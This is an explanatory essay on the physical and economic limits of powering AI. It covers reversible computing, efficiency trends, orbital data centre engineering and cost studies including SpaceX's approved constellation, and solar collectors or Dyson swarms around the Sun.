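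Keeping everything would soon fill the memory with intermediate results. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns the memory to its original blank state without erasing anything. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that classical physics, as far as anyone knows, sets no minimum on the energy such a computation uses.

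The energy saving costs speed. If a circuit charges a wire gradually instead of all at once, the energy it loses is roughly:

E ≈ (RC/t) × CV²

R is the wire's resistance, C its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and t the time the charging takes. Charging the wire over ten times as long cuts the energy loss to a tenth, but doing the same amount of computing in a day then requires ten times as many chips.

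At present prices, this would cost far more than it saved. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Buying nine more chips would cost $270,000 and save $2,700 in electricity over that period. That would change if chips became very cheap or if governments capped the heat that data centres could release. Reversible computing could then let AI keep growing on Earth for longer, which would give its owners an alternative to leaving the planet.

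Errors prevent the energy from reaching zero. Heat and small manufacturing flaws would still flip some bits, and a computer that corrects an error has to erase the information about what went wrong, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. Transistors also leak current all the time, so a chip that runs too slowly loses more energy to leakage than it saves. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that reversible computing can work at the speeds a superintelligence would need. It might not have to run each chip fast, though, since the brain does well with slow parts by using billions of them at once.

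Engineers have so far used the idea only in part. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* gives the example of a 2012 processor called Piledriver, whose clock circuit recovered some of its energy on each cycle. This cut the chip's energy use by 24%.

### Doing less computing for the same result

Landauer's limit gives the least energy needed to erase a bit, but not the number of bits a machine has to erase to prove a theorem or design a drug. Nobody knows that number, and better algorithms keep lowering it. Epoch AI found that the price of AI text at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that prices for particular tasks fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so energy use probably fell less.

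According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, its Blackwell chips, which include the B200, produce up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running one particular model. Raw arithmetic per watt on 16-bit numbers improved only about 1.6-fold, so nearly all of that gain must come from lower precision, faster connections and better software. The 50-fold figure is a manufacturer's best case and is weak evidence about typical use.

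Epoch AI has a more representative figure. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Some researchers still think AI is close to an energy limit. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes exponential energy use "for very incremental gains in function". That may be true of slightly improving the best models, but the energy needed to reach any fixed level of ability has been falling fast.

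### One superintelligence or trillions of copies

The energy needed to run one superintelligence is separate from the energy that a growing number of copies could use. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a system equivalent to a thousand brains would draw 1.7 MW on H100s. A system equivalent to a million brains would draw 1.7 GW, about 40% more than the largest data centre of late 2026. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, the million-brain system would draw 170 GW, which is less than 1% of humanity's energy use. A single superintelligence would need more power than the Earth could support only under the most extreme estimates of the brain's computing power.

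Training a superintelligence would also take energy. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, while training Grok 4 took some 90,000 times as much. Carlsmith gives an older example of an image-recognition model that took a billion times as much computing to train as to classify one picture. But a model needs to be trained only once, however many copies of it are run. If training a superintelligence took a thousand times as much energy as training Grok 4, it would use 310 terawatt-hours, about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year.

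Efficiency makes intelligence cheaper to run but doesn't limit total energy use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.7 kW costs about $1,500 a year, and the chip costs about $6,000 a year over five years. If that bought the work of a skilled professional, companies would want many copies. With chips 200 times as efficient, the electricity would cost about $7 a year, and companies would find uses for copies that nobody would pay for today. This is the same rebound effect as with chatbot answers, applied to whole workers.

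Recent figures support the reply. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because computing per dollar has improved about as fast as computing per watt. AI's power use has therefore followed spending on chips. At OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. That can't last long, but it shows how quickly demand can grow when software makes the requests.

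More efficient chips can delay reaching the Earth's limits, though not by much if growth is fast. With H100s and Carlsmith's central estimate, 670 TW would run about 390 billion brain-equivalents, or nearly 50 for every person alive. Chips 200 times as efficient would raise that to about 80 trillion. If the number of brain-equivalents doubled every year, it would grow from the first limit to the second in less than eight years. At 15% growth a year, it would take about 38 years.

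Power use would also grow faster once chips stopped becoming more efficient. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, power use rises about 1.9-fold a year. Without the efficiency gains, it would rise 2.6-fold a year, unless higher electricity bills slowed the growth in computing.

However efficient computing becomes, a superintelligence could still use more energy by computing more. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out how a structure around a star could compute at Landauer's limit using all the star's light. Such a machine would waste almost nothing and still use 20 trillion times as much power as humanity does. But its owners would have to want that much computing. A superintelligence that ran on a few megawatts and had no use for more copies of itself could stay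 on Earth indefinitely.

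## Engineering and cost studies of computing in orbit

Several companies plan to run AI off the Earth, even though AI uses only a tiny part of the power the planet could supply. An orbital data centre is one or more satellites that carry computer chips, generate electricity from sunlight and radiate their heat into space. Users on the ground send it requests and receive answers.

### How an orbital data centre works

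A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, according to a 2026 cost study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Designers can avoid this by choosing a dawn–dusk orbit, which passes close to both poles and stays above the line between day and night. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps the orbit facing the Sun as the Earth travels around the Sun.

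Panels in such an orbit are in sunlight about 95% of the time, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). With almost no night and no cloud or air in the way, each panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

Suppose a satellite's equipment draws 120 kW, enough for about 70 H100 chips with their overhead. Ordinary silicon panels lose about 8% of their output each year in orbit, so the satellite needs about 192 kW of panels at launch to still produce 120 kW after five years. Panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink V3 communications satellites would need an area of about 980 m² to supply that much power at launch. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that SpaceX's planned satellites are 70 to 75 metres in size.

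All 120 kW turns into heat. A vacuum has no air or water to carry the heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the size of radiator this takes. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces, Forethought's calculation comes to:

P = 2εσT⁴ − H

- P is the net heat that each square metre of panel sheds.
- ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates. It is 0.92 for a suitable white paint.
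- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴.
- T is the panel's temperature in kelvin.
- H is the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, about 137 W/m².

At 40 °C (313 K), the two faces together emit 1,003 W/m². Subtracting the absorbed heat leaves 866 W/m², so shedding 120,000 W takes about 139 m² (120,000/866).

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Panel area for 120 kW |
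|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 633 W | 190 m² |
| 40 °C | 866 W | 139 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,148 W | 105 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,485 W | 81 m² |

The radiator would therefore cover half to three-quarters of a tennis court at 20 to 40 °C. Chips slow down at around 83 °C and the coolant has to be colder than the chip, so about 60 °C is the practical maximum. Forethought's value for H is slightly too low, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs the Earth's infrared well. Correcting this makes the radiators only 6% to 8% larger at 20 to 40 °C.

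BCG is more pessimistic and estimates that a 100 kW satellite needs a radiator of about 400 m². Such a radiator would shed 250 W/m², roughly what Forethought's formula gives for a panel at 20 °C that radiates from only one face. BCG expects better designs to cut the area to about 170 m² and notes that SpaceX recently unveiled 110 m² radiators. A 110 m² radiator could shed 120 kW at about 56 °C if both faces radiate.

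A radiator's weight matters more than its area because launches are priced by the kilogram. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 W per kilogram, so shedding 120 kW would take more than 9 tonnes of them. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could manage 175 to 360 W per kilogram, which would cut the weight to 330 to 690 kg. Cooling would then make up 2% to 5% of the total cost, less than on Earth. The physics supports this estimate, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale, and BCG expects them to take another five to ten years.

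### Links, radiation and broken chips

The satellites would pass data to each other by laser. Commercial links now carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres. That is far too little for training a large model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Inference is much easier, because one satellite can answer a request by itself. Light takes only about 4 milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 km overhead and return, far less time than a model takes to write an answer, but BCG would keep live chat assistants on the ground too because of the delay.

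Radiation damages chips gradually and flips individual bits. A chip orbiting at 550 km behind 10 mm of aluminium would absorb a radiation dose of about 750 rad in five years. Google fired protons at its Trillium AI chip and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rad, but no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad. Standard error-correcting codes repair nearly all the flipped bits. BCG warns that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days.

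The radiation dose rises steeply with altitude. At 800 km it is between 1,000 and 2,000 rad a year, and Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 km to start degrading within a year or two even with shielding. SpaceX plans to put most of its satellites above 600 km, so the encouraging results at 550 km may not apply to them.

Chips also break for ordinary reasons, and a satellite has no technician on board to replace them. Forethought assumes that 9% fail each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 H100s that Meta ran on the ground. At that rate, 62% (0.91⁵) would still work after five years, and the panels and radiators that served the rest would be idle. Operators would probably accept the losses and replace whole satellites after about five years, when much better chips would be available anyway.

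### What companies have flown and what they plan

The computing hardware in orbit so far is tiny. In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite carrying one H100 chip, which draws at most 0.7 kW. That is less than a hundredth of the power a 120 kW satellite would use. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit.

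Google announced Project Suncatcher in the same month as Starcloud's launch. It would put Google's own AI chips on satellites that fly in clusters, a kilometre or less from each other. Over these short distances, lasers might carry 1 to 2 terabits a second, though the satellites would have to hold formation and aim their lasers very precisely. Starcloud's long-term plan avoids this difficulty by plugging modules of about 40 MW into one central structure, but nobody has yet assembled anything like that in space.

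SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the FCC for permission to fly up to one million data centre satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. In the application, as quoted in the FCC's notice, SpaceX called the fleet a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". It also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines for launching satellites and the bond that a company forfeits if it misses them.

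The FCC approved the network, now named Starmind, on 25 November 2026. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's own description of the decision as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part". The approved orbits reach only 1,002 km, and the order sets four deadlines:

| Date | Satellites that must be working in orbit |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
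| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | the full constellation |

Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reported that the authorisation did not specify whether SpaceX had to launch all one million satellites. But GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) and EconoTimes both give the 2040 deadline.

According to GeekRadar, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two altitude bands below 600 km. SpaceX must submit a final plan before using the other four, which start at 686 km or higher. The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wants the option of moving some into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun instead, and the FCC has deferred its decision on this.

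Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, notes that the FCC required no bond or environmental review and said it was not its job to judge whether orbital data centres would be profitable. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that tried to block the licence, but much of his case rests on launch figures that anyone can check.

### A million satellites in proportion

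A million satellites drawing 120 kW each would use 120 GW. That is four times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but only 0.6% of humanity's primary energy use. A Type II civilisation would harness the Sun's entire output, which is about 3 million billion times 120 GW.

Solar panels on Earth could easily supply the same power. At 10 acres of panels per megawatt, 0.12 TW around the clock would take about 4,900 km², less than the area of Delaware. At 30 acres per megawatt, it would take slightly more than the area of Connecticut, which is under 0.01% of the world's land.

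Launching the satellites would be much harder than finding that land. BCG calculates that launching 1 GW of computing would cost roughly $30 billion at today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram. That implies 20,000 tonnes per gigawatt, or 2.4 tonnes for a 120 kW satellite. Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, should carry about 150 tonnes, so a million of these satellites would need 16,000 launches. Forethought estimates that 145 launches would carry only about 0.5 GW, which implies heavier satellites and about 35,000 launches for the million.

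Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, according to Canales. By the start of December 2026, the rocket had reached orbit twice. At 145 launches a year, launching a million satellites would take 110 to 240 years. Each satellite lasts about five years, so keeping a million in service would require 200,000 replacements a year, or 9 to 19 launches a day. For comparison, SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025.

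SpaceX's stated goal is higher still, at 100 GW of orbital computing added each year. Its stock market filing, quoted by Canales, says this "will require thousands of launches per year". At 120 kW per satellite, SpaceX would need more than 800,000 satellites a year and would use up its whole licence in about 14 months. Forethought thinks regulators will probably raise the launch limits, since the present US administration strongly favours commercial space companies, but a later administration might not.

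### Why the cost studies disagree

Forethought bases its optimism on Starship. It assumes that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and estimates the cost of launching a kilogram from how often SpaceX can reuse each part:

| Reuse of Starship | Cost per kg |
|---|---|
| None | $475 |
| Booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | $228 |
| Both stages fly 10 times | $93 |
| Both stages fly 25 times | $51 |
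| Both stages fly 100 times | $19 |

SpaceX has flown its smaller Falcon boosters up to 33 times each, and typically about 15, so 10 to 25 flights is a reasonable hope for Starship's booster. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it must survive re-entry at more than 1,400 °C without expensive repairs. These figures are also SpaceX's own costs. Other companies would have to pay its prices, which could be higher because it might have no serious competitor for several years.

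Forethought then compares the cost of 1 GW of computing over five years. It gives the ground and orbital versions the same bill for computing hardware, $25.6 billion:

| Scenario | Total | Everything except computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, own power with batteries only | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
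| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, a data centre in orbit costs 28% more than one on the grid. It costs 7% less at $100 and 19% less at $50. The cheapest case also assumes that engineers can make the hardware 54% lighter than its equivalent on the ground, so cheap launches alone would not deliver the full saving.

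BCG estimates that computing in orbit costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years, against $230 million to $300 million on the ground, which makes it 2.5 to 3 times as expensive today. In what BCG considers a realistic scenario for the next five to ten years, launches become two-thirds cheaper and satellites half as heavy. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as on the ground, depending on how many satellites fail. Even with very cheap Starship launches and larger satellites, it would cost 1.1 to 1.2 times as much.

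Launch prices explain only part of the gap between the two studies. BCG attributes about a fifth of the orbital cost to launch, so even with free launches, computing in orbit would cost $530 million to $600 million per megawatt, about twice the cost on the ground. Roughly half of the total orbital cost, at least $330 million per megawatt, is for AI chips, which is more than BCG's figure for an entire ground data centre. BCG must therefore expect orbital operators to buy many more chips than ground operators, or much more expensive ones. Forethought assumes the same spending on chips in orbit and on the ground, and adds 38% to the cost of everything else in orbit to allow for failures.

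The studies therefore disagree mainly about how long chips would last and what it would cost to replace them, and nobody has enough experience of running chips in orbit to settle either question. Running a few hundred chips in space for two or three years would give better evidence than either model. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, whose estimates for computing in orbit ranged from 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground.

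Forethought's forecast also assumes that AI does not transform the economy in the meantime. A superintelligence might design better rockets and build robots to repair satellites, but it might also make solar farms, batteries and nuclear power stations much cheaper. It is therefore unclear whether its inventions would favour computing in orbit or on the ground.

### What cheap energy and quick permits are worth

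The main attraction of orbit is abundant sunlight, but even free power would cut the cost of an AI data centre by only about 9%. A 1 GW data centre on the grid costs $37.6 billion over five years, of which $3.5 billion is electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Power in orbit isn't free either, because somebody has to buy and launch the panels. Forethought's figures for Starlink-type panels give the cost of one kilowatt of continuous power as:

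C = $1,198 + 17.56 × L

The first number is the price of the panels, 17.56 is their weight in kilograms and L is the cost of launching a kilogram. A continuous kilowatt costs about $27,500 if launch costs $1,500 per kilogram, and $5,590 if launch costs $250. Forethought estimates that a kilowatt from a plant on the ground with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine also costs $5,590, so it puts the break-even launch cost for power at about $250 per kilogram.

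This comparison is biased towards space because it counts the full cost of a ground plant, most of which could last 20 years, against panels in orbit that last only five. If only a quarter of the ground plant's cost counts towards each five-year period, launches would have to cost about $11 per kilogram for space to break even, or about $77 with the lightest panels Forethought considers. Interest and replacing worn-out batteries would raise the ground plant's cost, so the true break-even price is higher, but probably well below $250. Forethought's comparison of total costs avoids this problem by spreading the cost of ground buildings and power plants over 20 years.

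Speed is a better argument for orbit. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait up to five years for a grid connection. If $25.6 billion of computing hardware lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $5 billion, which is more than its electricity would cost over all five years. A developer could order the chips later, but would then lose a year of sales. Companies might pay much more for orbit if it let them start sooner.

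SpaceX needs one satellite licence for its whole fleet, while a ground developer needs permits for every site and may face local opposition at each one. But developers can also build quickly on the ground. xAI opened its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days and installed its own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Forethought estimates that a data centre with its own solar panels and gas backup costs slightly less than one on the grid. Permissions can delay computing in orbit too, since SpaceX still needs approval for more launches and for most of its altitude bands. Governments could change any of these rules.

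### Debris, re-entry and the night sky

Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed SpaceX's application. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX in satellite internet, so their objections may be partly commercial, but the danger of collisions is real. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted by Newsweek, warned that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If 1% failed, there would be 10,000, almost as many as the 11,000 satellites SpaceX has in orbit now.

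Forethought considers debris a modest threat because Starlink satellites have had no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years. But a million satellites would accumulate that many satellite-years every ten days. The Starlink record is still compatible with a true rate as high as one such failure per 9,000 satellite-years, which for a million satellites would mean about 110 a year. Each strike could scatter fragments and cause more collisions. In the worst case, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome would make some orbits unusable.

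SpaceX's satellites already make more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year to avoid other objects, or 35 to 40 each. At the same rate per satellite, a million satellites would make more than one every second. SpaceX could arrange its own satellites to avoid each other, but it does not control other operators' satellites.

Old satellites leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere when they burn up, which may damage the ozone layer. Forethought estimates that 100 GW in orbit would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as current plans for large constellations. Parking dead satellites in higher orbits would avoid this pollution but leave the debris in space for a very long time. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and the American Astronomical Society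 are concerned about collisions and re-entries.

A week after the approval, the astronomers warned again that the fleet could disrupt their research, Keith (2026) reported in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky*. Satellites in constant sunlight always reflect it, and large ones in high orbits stay visible longer after sunset. GeekRadar adds that the satellites' heat could interfere with infrared telescopes. Engineers can darken a satellite's surface so that it reflects less light, but they can't eliminate the infrared, because radiators work by emitting it.

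Low orbit may therefore fill up at a much lower power than land would. A fleet drawing 0.12 TW already raises serious concerns about crowding, while solar panels on 10% of the world's land could produce 680 TW. Expanding the fleet much further would mean using higher orbits, where radiation is worse, or placing collectors around the Sun.

### Beaming power to Earth instead

Another way to use sunlight in space is to keep the chips on the ground and send the electricity down to them. A satellite would turn electricity from its solar panels into microwaves and aim them at a large field of antennas on the ground, which would turn them back into electricity. Designs usually put the satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where it would stay above the same spot and be in sunlight more than 99% of the time.

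A microwave beam spreads as it travels. The main spot on the ground is about 2.44 × λ × R/D wide, where λ is the wavelength, R the distance and D the width of the transmitter. For a 5.2 cm wavelength and a transmitter 1 km wide, the spot is about 4.6 km across, so even a small power station needs very large antennas.

Beaming power to the ground also loses energy at each step. If the transmitter converts 75% of the electricity into microwaves, the antenna field catches 84% of the beam and the receiver converts 80% of that back into electricity, about half of the original power arrives. By Forethought's figures, solar electricity in orbit would cost about $67 per megawatt-hour if launches cost $100 per kilogram. With half of it lost, the operator would have to charge about $135 per megawatt-hour delivered, compared with $80 for ordinary electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $135 doesn't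 cover the transmitter, the receiver or the longer trip to geostationary orbit.

An orbital data centre avoids these losses because it sends down only data. A request to an AI agent that takes 50 watt-hours of computing may produce a few pages of text, which a laser or radio link can carry with very little power. Most of the waste heat also stays in space, although about a quarter of the infrared from a radiator in low orbit reaches the Earth.

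For AI, computing in orbit makes more sense than beaming the power down to Earth, especially if the aim is to avoid the Earth's heat limit. But beaming would keep the chips where technicians can repair them, and the power could also run homes and factories, which can't move to orbit.

### Are companies being forced into orbit?

SpaceX told the FCC that computing in orbit could ease shortages of power, land and cooling on the ground. The company is still building on the ground despite those shortages, and EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Musk said it could add about 10 GW of AI capacity there in 2027. Its licence for orbit requires one working satellite by 2033.

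Companies want to put computers in space because it might become cheaper than building on Earth and might already involve fewer delays. SpaceX could also use its lead in rockets to dominate a new market. Computers in orbit would be hard for thieves to reach, although easier for an enemy to destroy. BCG expects customers to choose orbit for 10% to 15% of the AI data centre market by 2040, mainly for work that can wait and for data that governments want to keep out of foreign hands. Forethought thinks customers could choose space for much of the new capacity built in the 2030s, perhaps even most of it, if launches become cheap enough.

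None of the designs includes a crew or a base on another planet. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) shows SpaceX's planned satellite as large solar arrays around a central radiator, above the line between day and night. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the FCC described the satellite's purpose as processing data "to be used back here on Earth". Customers who moved to Mars would be much farther from these computers. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a question and its answer would take at least six minutes to make the round trip.

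## Calculations on planets and solar collectors around the Sun

Low Earth orbit may become crowded long before the computers there draw even one terawatt, so computers to meet demand beyond the Earth's limits would have to go farther out. The planet premise is that they would go to other planets. Whether that makes sense depends mainly on how much sunlight those planets catch, which is easy to calculate.

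### The planets' share of sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches a planet at distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². A planet of radius R blocks a disc with an area of πR², so its share of the Sun's output is:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The table gives the same calculation for every planet.

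| Planet | Share of the Sun's output | Power | Compared with Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 170,000 TW | 0.98 |
| Venus | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 300,000 TW | 1.7 |
| Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 173,000 TW | 1 |
| Mars | 0.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21,000 TW | 0.12 |
| Jupiter | 20 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 770,000 TW | 4.4 |
| Saturn | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 160,000 TW | 0.91 |
| Uranus | 0.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7,400 TW | 0.04 |
| Neptune | 0.08 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,900 TW | 0.02 |
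| All eight | 42 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 million TW | 9.2 |

All eight planets together catch one part in 240 million of the Sun's light, about 9.2 times the Earth's share. Nearly half of this light falls on Jupiter, which has no solid ground to build on. If demand had already reached the Earth's whole share and kept growing by 15% a year, covering every planet with perfect collectors would meet demand for another ln(9.2)/0.15, or about 15, years. If demand doubled every year, the collectors would meet it for just over three years. Adding Mars alone would meet demand for nine months at 15% growth.

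Even these figures are too generous. Panels lying flat all over a planet average only a quarter of the light they would catch if they faced the Sun in space at the same distance, because of night and slanting light. Sunlight at Mars is 43% as strong as at the Earth, or about 586 W/m², so the average there is about 147 W/m². A panel that always faced the Sun in space at the Earth's distance would collect nine times as much. Mars also has dust storms, one of which ended the mission of the solar-powered rover Opportunity in 2018.

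The other planets have worse problems. The surface of Venus is about 460 °C and permanently covered by cloud. Sunlight at Jupiter is 27 times weaker than at the Earth, so collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need only a twenty-seventh of the area to catch as much sunlight as Jupiter does. An answer from a computer near Jupiter would reach the Earth more than an hour after the question was sent.

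Collectors in open space can go where the light is strongest. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight is 6.7 times as strong as at Earth's. Collectors there with a total area of 19 million km², slightly larger than Russia, would catch as much sunlight as the entire Earth.

### From Dyson's shell to a swarm

The idea of surrounding the Sun with collectors began as an argument about growth. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson calculated that growth of 1% a year would multiply population and industry by a trillion in about 3,000 years. He expected "Malthusian pressures" to drive an intelligent species to use all the matter and energy it could reach. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would make a shell two to three metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years.

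This is close to the claim that growth will force humanity off the Earth, except that Dyson's aliens would use up a planet to build the shell and then live on the shell. Dyson was describing what other species might have done, and wrote that he was not arguing it would happen in our solar system.

Readers thought the shell was solid, and Dyson had to explain that he meant a loose swarm of objects in independent orbits. In a review of the idea, Wright (2020) works out why a solid shell would fail. The star's pulls on the parts of a perfectly even shell cancel out, so nothing would hold the shell in place, and a small push would make it drift until it hit the star. The star's gravity would also make the shell buckle.

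A swarm can collide with itself instead. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimated how long a collector on a random orbit would last before another one hit it:

t ≈ P / 2πF

P is the time one orbit takes and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, P is one year and F is about 1, so t is around two months. Lacki calculates that a chain reaction like Kessler syndrome could then grind the whole swarm to dust in days.

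*Dust to Dust* (2026) points out that a swarm surrounding a star needs orbits tilted at every angle. Lacki finds that even if builders separated these orbits carefully, the pull of planets could make them cross within some millions of years. A complete swarm would therefore need steering for as long as it existed.

A small swarm is much safer. A swarm at the Earth's distance that caught as much light as all eight planets would have an F of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, so each collector would last tens of millions of years on average, even on a random orbit. With collectors of one square kilometre each, the swarm would have over a billion of them, and a few dozen would still be hit every year. Operators would have to clear up the fragments, but a swarm could catch far more light than the planets do before collisions became an urgent danger.

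### How a swarm would compute

A swarm that runs computers absorbs sunlight and gives off all of that energy as infrared waste heat. The computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed reusing that heat. In his design, the Matrioshka brain, several swarms surround the star one inside another, like Russian dolls, and each outer swarm runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

Wright tested this idea in his 2023 analysis. He treated each swarm as a thin shell and assumed that its computers worked at Landauer's limit. The number of bits a shell can erase each second is then at most:

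r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

L is the star's output, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the shell's temperature and T* is the star's surface temperature, about 6,000 K for the Sun. A colder shell can do more computing because erasing a bit takes less energy. At 300 K, a complete shell around the Sun could erase about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

Suppose an inner shell is at temperature T₁ and an outer shell is at T₂. The inner shell's computing is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T*, and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which is what the outer shell could have done alone, so the inner shell adds nothing. If the equipment that turns light into power falls short of the theoretical best, the inner shell reduces the total.

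Nesting can help if the computers are far less efficient than Landauer's limit, as today's are. The amount of computing then depends on the total electricity, and the same energy can be turned into electricity more than once. A shell at 1,000 K could turn at most 83% of the Sun's output into electricity. The computers would turn all of that electricity back into heat, and a second shell at 300 K could turn 70% of the heat into electricity again. Together the shells could supply 153% of the Sun's output, compared with 95% for the 300 K shell alone. Wright finds that five shells, the coldest at 10 K, could reach 356%.

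The extra shells have serious drawbacks. The area a shell needs is proportional to 1/T⁴, where T is its temperature, so the one at 10 K would need 100 million times the area of the one at 1,000 K. The shell at 1,000 K would also be far too hot for any present AI chip.

Wright also found that a limited amount of material is most useful as close to the star as the equipment can survive. A collector farther out can be colder and therefore more efficient, but it catches much less light, and the loss of light matters more. Once a swarm catches most of the light, extra material adds little computing. Doubling the mass of a complete shell and moving it outwards would increase its computing by only about 20%. Builders who wanted the most computing from their material would therefore start near the Sun rather than expand outwards to Mars and the outer planets.

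A more exotic design uses dust instead of planets or solid collectors. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues, who calculate that if computing kept growing, in roughly a century it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They suggest that an advanced civilisation could compute with the carbon-rich dust that ageing stars blow off. The Sun will not produce such dust for billions of years.

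### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for building a complete swarm is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studying why nobody has seen any aliens, and wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread. The title refers to how long a swarm around the Sun would have to run to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

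Mercury was chosen as the source of material for the solar collectors because it is close to the Sun, rich in metal and fairly easy to take apart. Taking it apart completely against its own gravity would require 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Humanity would need 2.8 billion years to use that much energy at today's rate, but the Sun emits it in 79 minutes.

The work would go in a loop. Machines on Mercury mine rock and metal and fling them into space with electromagnetic launchers, and factories turn the material into mirrors and heat engines, which go into orbit around the Sun. These collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

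- The work starts with 1 km² of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful power at Mercury.
- A tenth of that power goes into launching material, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is usable. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, it comes to 3.9 kg/m², as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

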